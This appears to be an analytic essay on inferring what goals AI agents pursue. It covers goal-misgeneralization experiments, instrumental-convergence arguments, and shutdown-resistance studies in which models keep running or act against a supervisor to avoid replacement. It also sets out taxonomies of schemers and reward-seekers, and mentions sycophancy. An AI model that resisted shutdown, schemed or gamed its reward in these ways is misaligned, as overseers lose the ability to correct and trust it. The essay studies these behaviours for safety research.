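Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and body slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. Other successful questioners, including Pfungst, did the same without knowing it. Once Pfungst learned to control these movements, he could get any answer he liked from Hans without asking a question.

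So Hans had learned something like "tap until the head comes up", which had earned him the same carrots as counting would have. The head movement occurred in lesson after lesson, but nobody recording the lessons would have written it down. According to Stumpf, even visitors who had heard about the movements left saying they couldn't see any.

### From a horse to a horse detector

Programs that learn to label images can also rely on correlated cues. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that an older kind of classifier, trained to detect horses in photographs, relied on a photographer's tag, while the neural network they compared it with did not. In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave the name shortcut learning to the general pattern, in which a system does well in training by using a cue that happens to accompany the right answer. Someone listing what the classifier might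 be detecting would not think of the tag by considering only what horses look like, but might find it by looking for anything the horse photographs shared.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) compares shortcut learning to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations although its training reward was correct. Here the shortcut is in what the agent pursues. A horse detector that relies on a tag in the image just gives a wrong label when the tag is missing, whereas an agent can use all its skills to get to the wrong place.

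### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. A program generated the levels, so their layouts varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

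Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels did much to prevent this. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level would go for coins anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region near the corner, the corner no longer predicted its location perfectly, but the agent kept going there until the region was quite large. Investigators who list correlated cues should therefore include those that accompanied the reward most of the time as well as those that always did.

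In a third game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The training levels make it easy to come up with "collect keys" as a candidate goal, but few people would have guessed that the agent would pursue the keys in the display.

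Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler for the network than the intended goal, or that the agent meets more often. Keys are a proxy of the second kind. These two rules could help investigators decide which correlated cues to list first. But the experiments are only weak evidence that such a list would usually contain the true goal, because the experimenters had arranged the main correlations themselves and knew where to look.

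### What the follow-up tests left open

The CoinRun agent's goal might have been to move right or to reach the tall wall that always stood beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 trials in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, which is strong evidence against the wall being its goal.

Training also produced a second network, the critic, which estimates how much more reward the agent is likely to get and guides its learning. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and they hardly changed when the experimenters added or removed the coin. The two networks trained together on the same levels but learned different proxies.

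"Go right" is still not the only goal that fits the behavior. An agent that wanted to get as far as possible from its starting point would have done the same, because it always started at the left. Starting the agent at the right end would distinguish the two goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain the behavior and say that, for their purposes, it was enough to show that a plausible proxy exists, but predicting what an agent will do next requires more than that.

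The agent also got the coin somewhat more often than it would have by accident, so it may not have been completely indifferent to the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a small overperformance in a similar agent and gives a plausible explanation, which is that the agent was only good at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials. This fits the obvious hypothesis that it had learned to seek yellow things, but it also fits a goal of seeking bright things, because a yellow gem is brighter than a red line. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) obtained the same result in smaller, simpler mazes. It also notes that even an agent that moves at random usually reaches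 one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching an object is poor evidence that the agent was seeking it.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal or is just confused. They compute how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal on a list, and how probable it is if the agent is following a rule without a goal. This worked in a small grid, where the list had one goal for every square the agent could reach. The method classified an agent that went to the door's old position as pursuing a goal, but not one that got stuck when its starting point changed. However, an agent whose goal isn't on the list might appear to have no goal. Langosco and colleagues say it is generally hard to define a useful set of prior probabilities over goals.

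### Preferences among 24 objects

In these experiments, the agents had one training goal and the investigators compared two or three candidates. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally whether we can predict what an agent will pursue if we know its whole training history.

They trained 12 agents to reach an object in a maze, one agent for each combination of color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They then gave copies of each agent a second stage of training, one copy for each of the eight red or black objects, which produced another 96 agents. They tested all 108 in mazes with two objects, adding a new color (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond). Each agent played 100 rounds with each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 objects. They later added 190 agents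 whose training mazes had also contained an object that earned no reward.

Training did not require an agent's choices between objects to be consistent, so an agent might have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess federations do for players, so that a bigger difference in scores means a more lopsided preference. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Across all 298 agents, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.7 percent of the time, excluding near-ties. So the agents mostly had consistent rankings, even of objects they had never seen.

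Shape usually counted for more than color in Brown and Young's agents, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. So neither "networks follow color" nor "networks follow shape" is a safe rule for listing candidate goals. Brown and Young's agents also differed from one another. One trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds.

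Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the old preference interfered with learning a new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

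### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with just 10 numbers and simulates how training would change them. It works like this:

1. Describe each object by its features, from a list of four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and a 0 for the other eight. Call this list $\phi$.
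2. Give the imaginary agent 10 adjustable numbers, $w$. The value it places on an object is $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The table $S$ sets how fast the agent learns about each feature, and how much learning about one feature affects the others.
3. Convert values into choices. The probability that the agent reaches object $a$ when $b$ is also in the maze is $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1)$, where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
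4. Simulate the first stage of training by changing $w$ in 100 small steps, each in the direction that best increases the probability of reaching the goal, plus a bonus for unpredictability with strength $\tau$. Without other objects in the training maze, the bonus makes the goal's value level off at $1/\tau$.
5. If there was a second stage, continue from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the choices of real agents, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to reduce the errors.

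The last step is needed only once. After that, the same 57 fitted numbers give predictions for any training history that uses these features.

The simulation has an approximate shortcut. Let $M = SS^{T}$, a table of how similar the features are from the network's point of view. If $w$ starts at zero, then after training on goal $g$ the value of another object $x$ is

$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi_x \cdot M\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot M\phi_g}$$

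Brown and Young's fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, so the training goal itself ends up with a value of 1/0.698 = 1.43. In $M$, a feature's similarity to itself measures how strongly it drives learning. It is 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black, which was also the color of the maze walls. Putting the fitted numbers into the formula gives these values:

| Training goal | Object with the same color | Object with the same shape |
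| --- | --- | --- |
| Red diamond | Red plus: 1.04 | Blue diamond: 0.60 |
| Red cross | Red plus: 0.42 | Blue cross: 0.90 |

The first agent should prefer red things and the second should prefer crosses, as the real ones did.

The same arithmetic explains the effects of a second stage. After training on a blue diamond, the blue diamond has a value of 1.43. Training on a red cross then changes $w$ only enough to raise the red cross to 1.43, which lowers the blue diamond only slightly, to 1.30. If the first goal was a red diamond, the red cross already has a value of 0.60 before training on it starts, because it is red. It needs only 58 percent of the increase it would have needed from zero, so the agent learns correspondingly less about crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking, and a model of it partly inspired Brown and Young.

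The method picked the object an agent preferred 87.7 percent of the time, leaving out pairs that the agent chose about equally often. Among rounds in which the agent reached one of the two objects, it was right 79.0 percent of the time. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.3 percent on the first measure, and one that ignored the order of the stages scored 87.1 percent, so knowing every goal in an agent's history mattered much more than knowing their order. A version fitted only on agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages far better than uniform guessing did. Investigators could use these predictions to add candidates they would otherwise miss, such as "reach blue things" for an agent that has most recently been chasing red crosses.

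The predictions use only the ten features that Brown and Young chose, but their table $M$ hints that the agents were using another one. Diamond is quite similar to circle (1.28) but not at all to hollow diamond (0.00), which has the same outline. Ring is closer to hollow diamond (0.73) than to circle (0.25). Perhaps the agents were responding partly to whether a shape is solid or hollow, which is not on the list. The method can only record that training on diamonds makes circles attractive, and a person has to look at the numbers and think of the reason.

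Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. The features of colored shapes in a maze are obvious, but nobody has a list of the features in the text that a language model learns from.

### Training without a named proxy

Developers can sometimes prevent goal misgeneralization without listing any proxies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train the agent against an adversary, a program that keeps choosing the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score.

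Suppose the door had been at the left end in one training run out of a thousand. "Go right" would then score 0.999 on average, and ordinary training might never correct it because the remaining gain is so small. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever levels that separate the two goals are rarer than the margin of error at which training stops. The adversary would choose the left-hand door every time, because "go right" has the maximum regret of 1 there. They also prove, assuming the agent can observe which level it is in, that if training gets the worst-case regret within some margin of the minimum, the agent's average score on any mixture of the available levels is within that margin of the best possible. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

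*CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the test levels without reward information and ended up pursuing the coin. Developers can do this only if they have access to the new levels.

The adversary doesn't need a description of the proxy, but it can only choose from levels that the developers' software can produce, and the reward has to be correct in those levels. If the software could move the door, the adversary would separate it from the right end of the corridor. If the software always drew the lamp above the door, the agent could still learn to go to the lamp, however often the adversary moved the two together.

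## Candidates borrowed from human drives

Investigators can also borrow candidates from human psychology. People want to stay alive, find things out and be respected, so an investigator might list self-preservation, curiosity and status among an AI agent's possible goals. The reason could be that people have these drives, that the drives would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, or that the agent learned from human writing. These reasons apply to different agents and predict different behavior.

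### Why an agent might have a human drive

The analogy with people is weak on its own. Humans have their drives because evolution favored ancestors who avoided danger and got along with their group. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, allows that even an alien would probably care about food and injury, because it also evolved, and that one from a social species might care about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of this. Bostrom borrows the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of pulp science fiction covers showing a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably never asked whether an insect would.

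The argument from usefulness doesn't depend on AI systems resembling humans. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) uses the word "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, which presents the paper, Omohundro (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. It can't play chess while switched off, so if it were capable enough, it would try to stay on. It would also try to acquire energy and matter, which help with almost any goal. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is the general claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain means, such as surviving and keeping their present goals, because these make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue a means without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

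An agent that wants to survive only as a means to another goal should sometimes give up its life willingly. The chess robot should welcome a faster replacement if it cares about how many games get played, whoever plays them, but not if it values its existence for its own sake.

Gallow, a philosopher, disputes the inference that an agent is likely to pursue whatever would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help him achieve his own ends, but he isn't likely to pursue it because of the time it would take. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favor one and infinitely many favor the other. He finds that such an agent is still more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires or leave it more choices later. He finds no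 such bias toward survival or acquiring resources. But training doesn't draw desires at random. Gallow grants that an agent trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task, but sets the point aside.

Investigators can avoid the dispute by asking, for each goal already on their list, whether being switched off would interfere with it. An agent that wants to reach the blue door has a reason to stay on until it gets there, but not afterwards. Survival needs its own entry on the list only as an end, because investigators can already predict survival as a means from the other goals.

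### Characters learned from text

The third reason to expect human drives applies only to agents that learned from human writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, argue that a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, because predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person. Further training then refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that human-like behavior "appears to be the default" and not something developers have to instill.

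Some of their evidence is odd behavior that training is unlikely to have rewarded. When asked why humans crave sugar, a Claude model referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order itself and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. They also cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to a model's early training data. This made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of good behavior made it behave better.

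Marks and colleagues say their model "constrains the hypothesis space", because dangerous behavior should come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. If they are right, the true goal would usually be one that people already have a name for, which would help anyone writing a list of candidate goals.

They are unsure how complete the model is. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch pursue winning without having read about anyone who wanted to win, and more reinforcement learning might give language models goals that no character has. For example, they suggest that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, although none of the characters wants attention. Looking inside the network may not settle the matter, since the parts that come from human text may also be the easiest for researchers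 to interpret.

Some of the characters in the text are AIs. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write about making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. So human writing is also a source of the schemers and reward-seekers that theories of AI risk describe.

### The shutdown tests

Researchers have tested self-preservation more directly than any other drive. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) calls a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research the most comprehensive so far. The researchers gave thirteen models a series of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later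 problems.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when given a clearer instruction to accept the shutdown even if it interrupted the task. When the prompt added that this instruction took priority over all others, the rate fell to 2 percent.

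Thorstad doesn't find the high initial rates of resistance surprising, because the researchers had told the models to do a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt the task. He adds that this is one study of one task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

The study compares two candidate goals but does not distinguish between them. An agent whose goal is to finish the math would resist a shutdown partway through, and so would an agent whose goal is to keep running, just as "reach the door" and "go right" both sent the corridor agent to the right. Distinguishing between the two goals requires testing a shutdown after the math is done.

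### Rajamanoharan and Nanda's reanalysis

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did this in 2025. They suspected that the models were confused by conflicting instructions, and built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, because a run counted as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately after the warning. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

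| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7 percent |
| A shutdown warning may come, and the model should allow it | 84 percent |
| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else, and here is how to comply | 100 percent |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100 percent |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the math is finished | 100 percent |

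OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

A simple model shows what these results can and can't exclude. Let $g$ be how much staying on helps the agent with its task, $s$ the value it places on staying on for its own sake, and $w$ the weight of its reasons for allowing the shutdown, including any instruction to do so. The agent resists when

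$$g + s > w$$

During the math, $g$ is large, so resistance is weak evidence about $s$. After the math, $g$ is zero and the agent resists only if $s > w$. All three models complied, so $s$ was smaller than $w$ but not necessarily zero. Rajamanoharan and Nanda likewise say that their results do not rule out a mild preference for survival. Also, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

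The tests also depend on the models taking the shutdown seriously. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the warning might be part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply in the first version, and in 89 percent of such runs in the second. A model that doubts the threat may readily evade it as part of the game or just as readily accept it, so the 100 percent compliance of models facing replacement is weaker evidence than it looks.

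Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which eliminated less of the resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda got the same result when they tested Palisade's wording, so the models are very sensitive to how the instruction is phrased. One of Palisade's researchers has since agreed with Nanda that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, not from a general motive to survive.

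These results are compatible with instrumental convergence, since a model that resists shutdown to finish its math is doing what Omohundro's chess-playing robot would do. But the tests favor "finish the assigned task" over "keep running" as the candidate goal. The difference matters in practice because users choose the task and can say when to stop, whereas a wish to survive would carry over to every task.

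Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut them down, and Claude 4 acted against the supervisor to prevent it. In a variant, they gave the models no goal and said the replacement would have the same priorities. Most of the models still acted to prevent the replacement. Without a task, $g$ should be close to zero, and harming a supervisor should make $w$ large, so this looks like evidence for $s$. But the models often reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it, which makes $g$ positive again. The researchers suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and the models' suspicion of the set-up.

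Investigators who list only self-preservation may also miss a related goal. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the models might have picked this up from human data or have a general aversion to harming other agents. In the tests above, a model with the goal "prevent any model from being shut down" would have behaved the same way as one with the goal "keep running".

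### Curiosity

Some agents are curious because developers made them so. In a large maze, an agent rewarded only at the exit may never find it and so never learn anything. Developers can add a bonus for novelty by having a second network predict what the agent will see next and rewarding the agent in proportion to the prediction error. Familiar places become predictable and stop yielding the bonus, so the agent moves on to new ones.

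The bonus fails if something in the maze is always unpredictable, which researchers call the noisy-TV problem. Suppose the corridor has a television that is visible only from the left end and shows black (0) or white (1) at random on every move. The best prediction is always 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. If the bonus is a tenth of the error, an agent that watches for all 100 moves of a run earns 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5. Walking to the door earns 1, plus a very small bonus because the agent already knows the corridor. Rewarding the decrease in the error would fix this, because predictions of a random screen don't improve.

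Anyone who reads this agent's scoring program can list "see unpredictable things" as a candidate goal without inferring curiosity from behavior or borrowing it from psychology. The word "curiosity" would mislead them, since a curious person eventually gets bored with static.

Ordinary language models get no such bonus. They begin by learning to predict text that somebody else has chosen, which gives them no reason to seek out surprises. Curiosity could still be useful to them. Omohundro expected advanced systems to want to understand their own workings, though Gallow found no general bias toward improving one's own mind. Models could also pick up curiosity from their training text, which includes many inquisitive characters.

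Behavior that looks curious often fits these explanations equally well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face might have been curious about their test's scorer, but understanding a scorer is also a good way to get a high score. Investigators could offer such agents information that takes a little effort to get and can't affect the score. Only an agent that values the information for itself should make that effort. The language model that picked up a useless key in a grid might have been exploring, or it might have learned from stories and games that keys are worth having. If it was curious, the model should lose interest once it had examined the key, and a strange new pebble should attract it just as much.

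### Status and approval

Status is a person's standing relative to others, whereas approval is somebody's good opinion, which everyone in a group can have at once. "Get approval" is a good candidate goal for a language model because developers reward answers that raters like. A model could also pick up flattery from human writing. Marks and colleagues describe patterns of activity inside a model that respond to text in which people are sycophantic, meaning they flatter or agree to please. When researchers artificially strengthened these patterns, the Assistant became sycophantic too.

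These findings are about approval, and there is very little direct evidence that AI models seek status. The argument from usefulness gives some indirect support for status-seeking. Bostrom notes that an agent might change its goals to make a good impression on potential partners, who could then trust it to keep its side of a bargain. But that agent would want a good reputation only to make bargains. Human writing is full of people competing for rank, so "outrank others" belongs on the list of candidate goals for a language model, but with a low prior.

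A test would need a situation in which seeking status and seeking approval lead to different behavior. Investigators could show a model its own answer and a rival's better one, and have the user say they would be pleased by an honest comparison. A model that wants approval should praise the rival's answer, and one that wants status should praise its own. In some trials, investigators would also have to swap the labels showing who wrote each answer, because a model might simply prefer its own style of writing.

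### Parsimony and denial

Psychologists who study animals have argued for over a century about when to credit them with human motives. In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called Morgan's canon, the rule that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Clever Hans is the standard example of why the rule is useful. The primatologist Frans de Waal thought scientists also make the opposite mistake of ruling out in advance that animals share human traits, which he called anthropodenial. If two closely related species act alike in similar circumstances, he argued, the simplest assumption is that they do so for similar reasons, since otherwise evolution must have produced the same behavior in two different ways.

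AI agents share no ancestors with us, so de Waal's argument doesn't apply to the corridor agent. For language models, though, Marks and colleagues make a similar argument based on training text instead of ancestry. They argue that a network that can already simulate people will probably reuse that ability when further training calls for goal-directed behavior, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. On this view, a human-like explanation may be the simpler one, and Morgan's canon doesn't clearly count against it.

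Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue for caution in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers, who raised her like a child, collected such anecdotes without asking how often a combination that good would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded all the interactions between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, as von Osten had done with Hans.

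Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in research on scheming: too much reliance on anecdote, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. They think shutdown tests may only show that a model wavers when its instructions conflict. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better would presumably waver too, which would not be alarming. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results fit this account well, since the resistance disappeared along with the conflict. The emails variant fits it less well, because the models there had no assigned goal that conflicted with the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues object instead that the designers of the emails scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

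They also compare a language model to an actor who is willing to jail dissidents on stage, which is no evidence of how the actor behaves at home. Marks and colleagues use the same comparison and agree that it may be a mistake to attribute goals to the network, but they argue that users deal with the character, and that knowing the character's goals helps to predict what it will do next. The disagreement is then about an empirical question, whether the Assistant stays the same character from one situation to another. If a drive shows up only in one contrived story, it is part of that story's script rather than one of the Assistant's goals.

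Morgan's canon is a rule for accepting explanations. Investigators who used it to choose which hypotheses to list would give every human drive a prior of zero before running a test. The ape researchers made the reverse mistake. They listed the exciting hypothesis and left out the dull one, that an animal might sign more or less at random until food arrived. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs, nearly all of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Once Terrace added the dull hypothesis to the list, he could check it against his own recordings.

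## Candidates taken from theories of AI risk

Writers on AI risk have also listed possible goals. They ask which motives would lead an agent to do well in training, and which of those would make it dangerous later. Investigators can copy candidates from these lists, so it matters how the writers compiled them and what they left out.

### Three lists

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) compares training an AI system to an eight-year-old hiring an adult to run a company the child owns. In the version told in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, the child can judge applicants only by a work trial or an interview, without résumés or references, and the money attracts many applicants. "Saints" really want to help. "Sycophants" want to please the child in the short run, even if the child suffers for it later, and "schemers" want the money and power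 for themselves. All of them might do well in the interview, just as models with any of these motives might do well in training.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, replaced the analogy with a series of questions. Does the model understand how developers train it, and does it aim at the reward? Carlsmith calls this training-gaming. If it does, does it want reward for its own sake or as a means to power? If it doesn't, does it want the thing that developers reward, or something else? The answers give four classes:

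| Carlsmith's class | What the model wants | Closest match in Cotra's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | High reward in the current episode | Sycophant |
| Schemer | Power later, for itself or other AIs, with high reward as a means | Schemer |
| Training saint | The thing that developers reward | Saint |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Some other goal that also earned high reward | None |

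(An episode is roughly the stretch of time whose results training pushes the model to care about.)

Cotra's list has no category for the corridor agent that simply goes right, or for the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Cotra's saints also differ from training saints. OpenAI rewarded its boat for hitting targets but wanted it to finish the race, so a boat that wanted to hit targets would be a training saint but not one of Cotra's.

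In January 2026, Mallen derived a list from cause and effect, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood is an AI safety organization). An agent's actions earn reward, the reward changes its weights, and the motives that survive this process influence what the AI does after deployment. Mallen sorts motives by where on this chain they aim, which gives three families. The three coding agents that Mallen and Shlegeris described are an example of each. Fitness-seekers want the influence, or something just before it on the chain, such as reward. Schemers want something that the influence would help them get, and "kludges" are mixtures of motives aimed at earlier points. Mallen divides fitness-seekers further:

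- A reward-on-the-episode seeker is the same as in Carlsmith's list.
- A return-on-the-action seeker cares only about the return on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards from then on, with later ones counting for less.
- A deployment-influence seeker wants to influence what the AI does after deployment, and would give up reward to get that.

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 2, and each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10 percent. The return on waiting is 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70, so a return-on-the-action seeker takes the 1, while a reward-on-the-episode seeker waits for the 2. But developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode, and then the two seekers behave identically. Investigators who had only seen such episodes would have no reason to distinguish them.

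### What a complete list would be

Each writer found something missing from earlier lists. Carlsmith thinks that a list by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has no obvious place for models that want reward. Hubinger replied that his class of models that value human approval covers them. Mallen argues that people who focus on reward miss other motives that are at least comparably plausible. This looks like a small version of Stanford's history of unconceived alternatives, although most of the additions were closely related to known classes.

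Carlsmith's questions nearly make his list of four classes complete by definition. A model with a goal either games its training or it doesn't, and if it doesn't, it wants either the rewarded thing or something else. But a model could seek reward as a means to something other than power. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants its designers to get raises, which fits none of the four classes. Adding a class for "any other reason to seek reward" would complete the list.

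The price of completeness is a remainder class, here "some other goal". Both "go right" and "go to the lamp" belong to it. Suppose investigators think these two are its only members and equally likely, and assume 10 percent errors as before. If the lamp is at the left end, the class gives a move to the left a probability of

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.9 = 0.5$$

A coin toss would work as well. With more members, the investigators would need to assign a weight to each, including those they hadn't thought of, which is the same difficulty as with the catch-all hypothesis. The class implies that the agent will lose reward in some situation where a training saint would not, but not which one.

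Even the better-defined classes include AIs with many different goals. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Hubinger and colleagues, developers train a robot to go to place A, but its goal is to reach place B. It goes to A during training so that training won't change its goal, and later goes to B. Investigators who correctly concluded that the robot was a schemer would expect it to stop going to A at some point, but they wouldn't know where it would go instead, because scheming can serve many goals. Reward-seekers also vary. One might tamper with the sensors that record its behavior, another might manipulate the raters, and a third might change the numbers in a database.

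Mallen chose an informative list over a complete one and calls the three families "central but non-exhaustive". The families also cover only motives that lead to near-optimal performance in training, so an agent with a wasteful habit that training failed to remove would not fit any of them.

How much this matters depends on how probable the missing goals are. Turner's argument that reward need not become the agent's goal suggests that many agents will end up in the remainder class. Carlsmith accepts that training for reward does not settle which goal the agent ends up with, but still thinks it natural to favor goals close to reward. Such goals lead to high reward, and developers can find and penalize a goal like curiosity by training the model in situations where following its curiosity earns less reward. That works only if the developers think of curiosity or happen to train the model in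 such a situation. The developers of the corridor agent neither thought of the lamp as a possible goal nor trained the agent in a situation where pursuing it earned less.

### Goals that change with context

Carlsmith and Mallen both expect real models to have mixed motives, but mostly analyze pure types. Their schemers and reward-seekers have one goal in every situation. A model might instead pursue high test scores when it writes code and approval when it chats. Mallen's "kludge" category could include such a model, but no one could tell from the label alone which motive applies when.

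Suppose the corridor agent goes to the lamp when the lamp is lit and to the right end when it is dark. The investigators run 20 trials with the lamp's position random and the lamp lit in half of them. "Go to the lamp" matches all 10 lit trials and about 5 of the dark ones, while "go right" matches all 10 dark trials and about 5 of the lit ones. Since each candidate matches about 15 of the 20 trials, the investigators might conclude that the agent has one of the two goals but pursues it unreliably. If they sorted the trials by whether the lamp was lit, they would see that the agent always went to the lamp when it was lit and always went right when it was dark. If they had kept the lamp lit throughout, "go to the lamp" would have matched all 20 trials, and they would have been wrong about what the agent does when the lamp is dark.

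Lists leave out goals that vary by situation because there are so many possible combinations. With 10 candidate goals and 6 kinds of situation, there are 10⁶, or a million, ways to assign a goal to each kind. Whoever writes the list also has to decide what counts as a different kind of situation, and an agent may divide situations in ways no person would.

### No coherent goal

An agent may also have no stable goal. In a 2023 essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. In a survey for the essay, five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey was small and measured only opinions, and one reader replied that an agent can seem less coherent without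 being less goal-directed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for the same pattern in the errors of AI models. (Sohl-Dickstein, who works at Anthropic, is one of them.) They gave each question to the same model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

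$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, as it would if it consistently pursued the wrong goal, and a value of 1 means its mistakes follow no consistent pattern.

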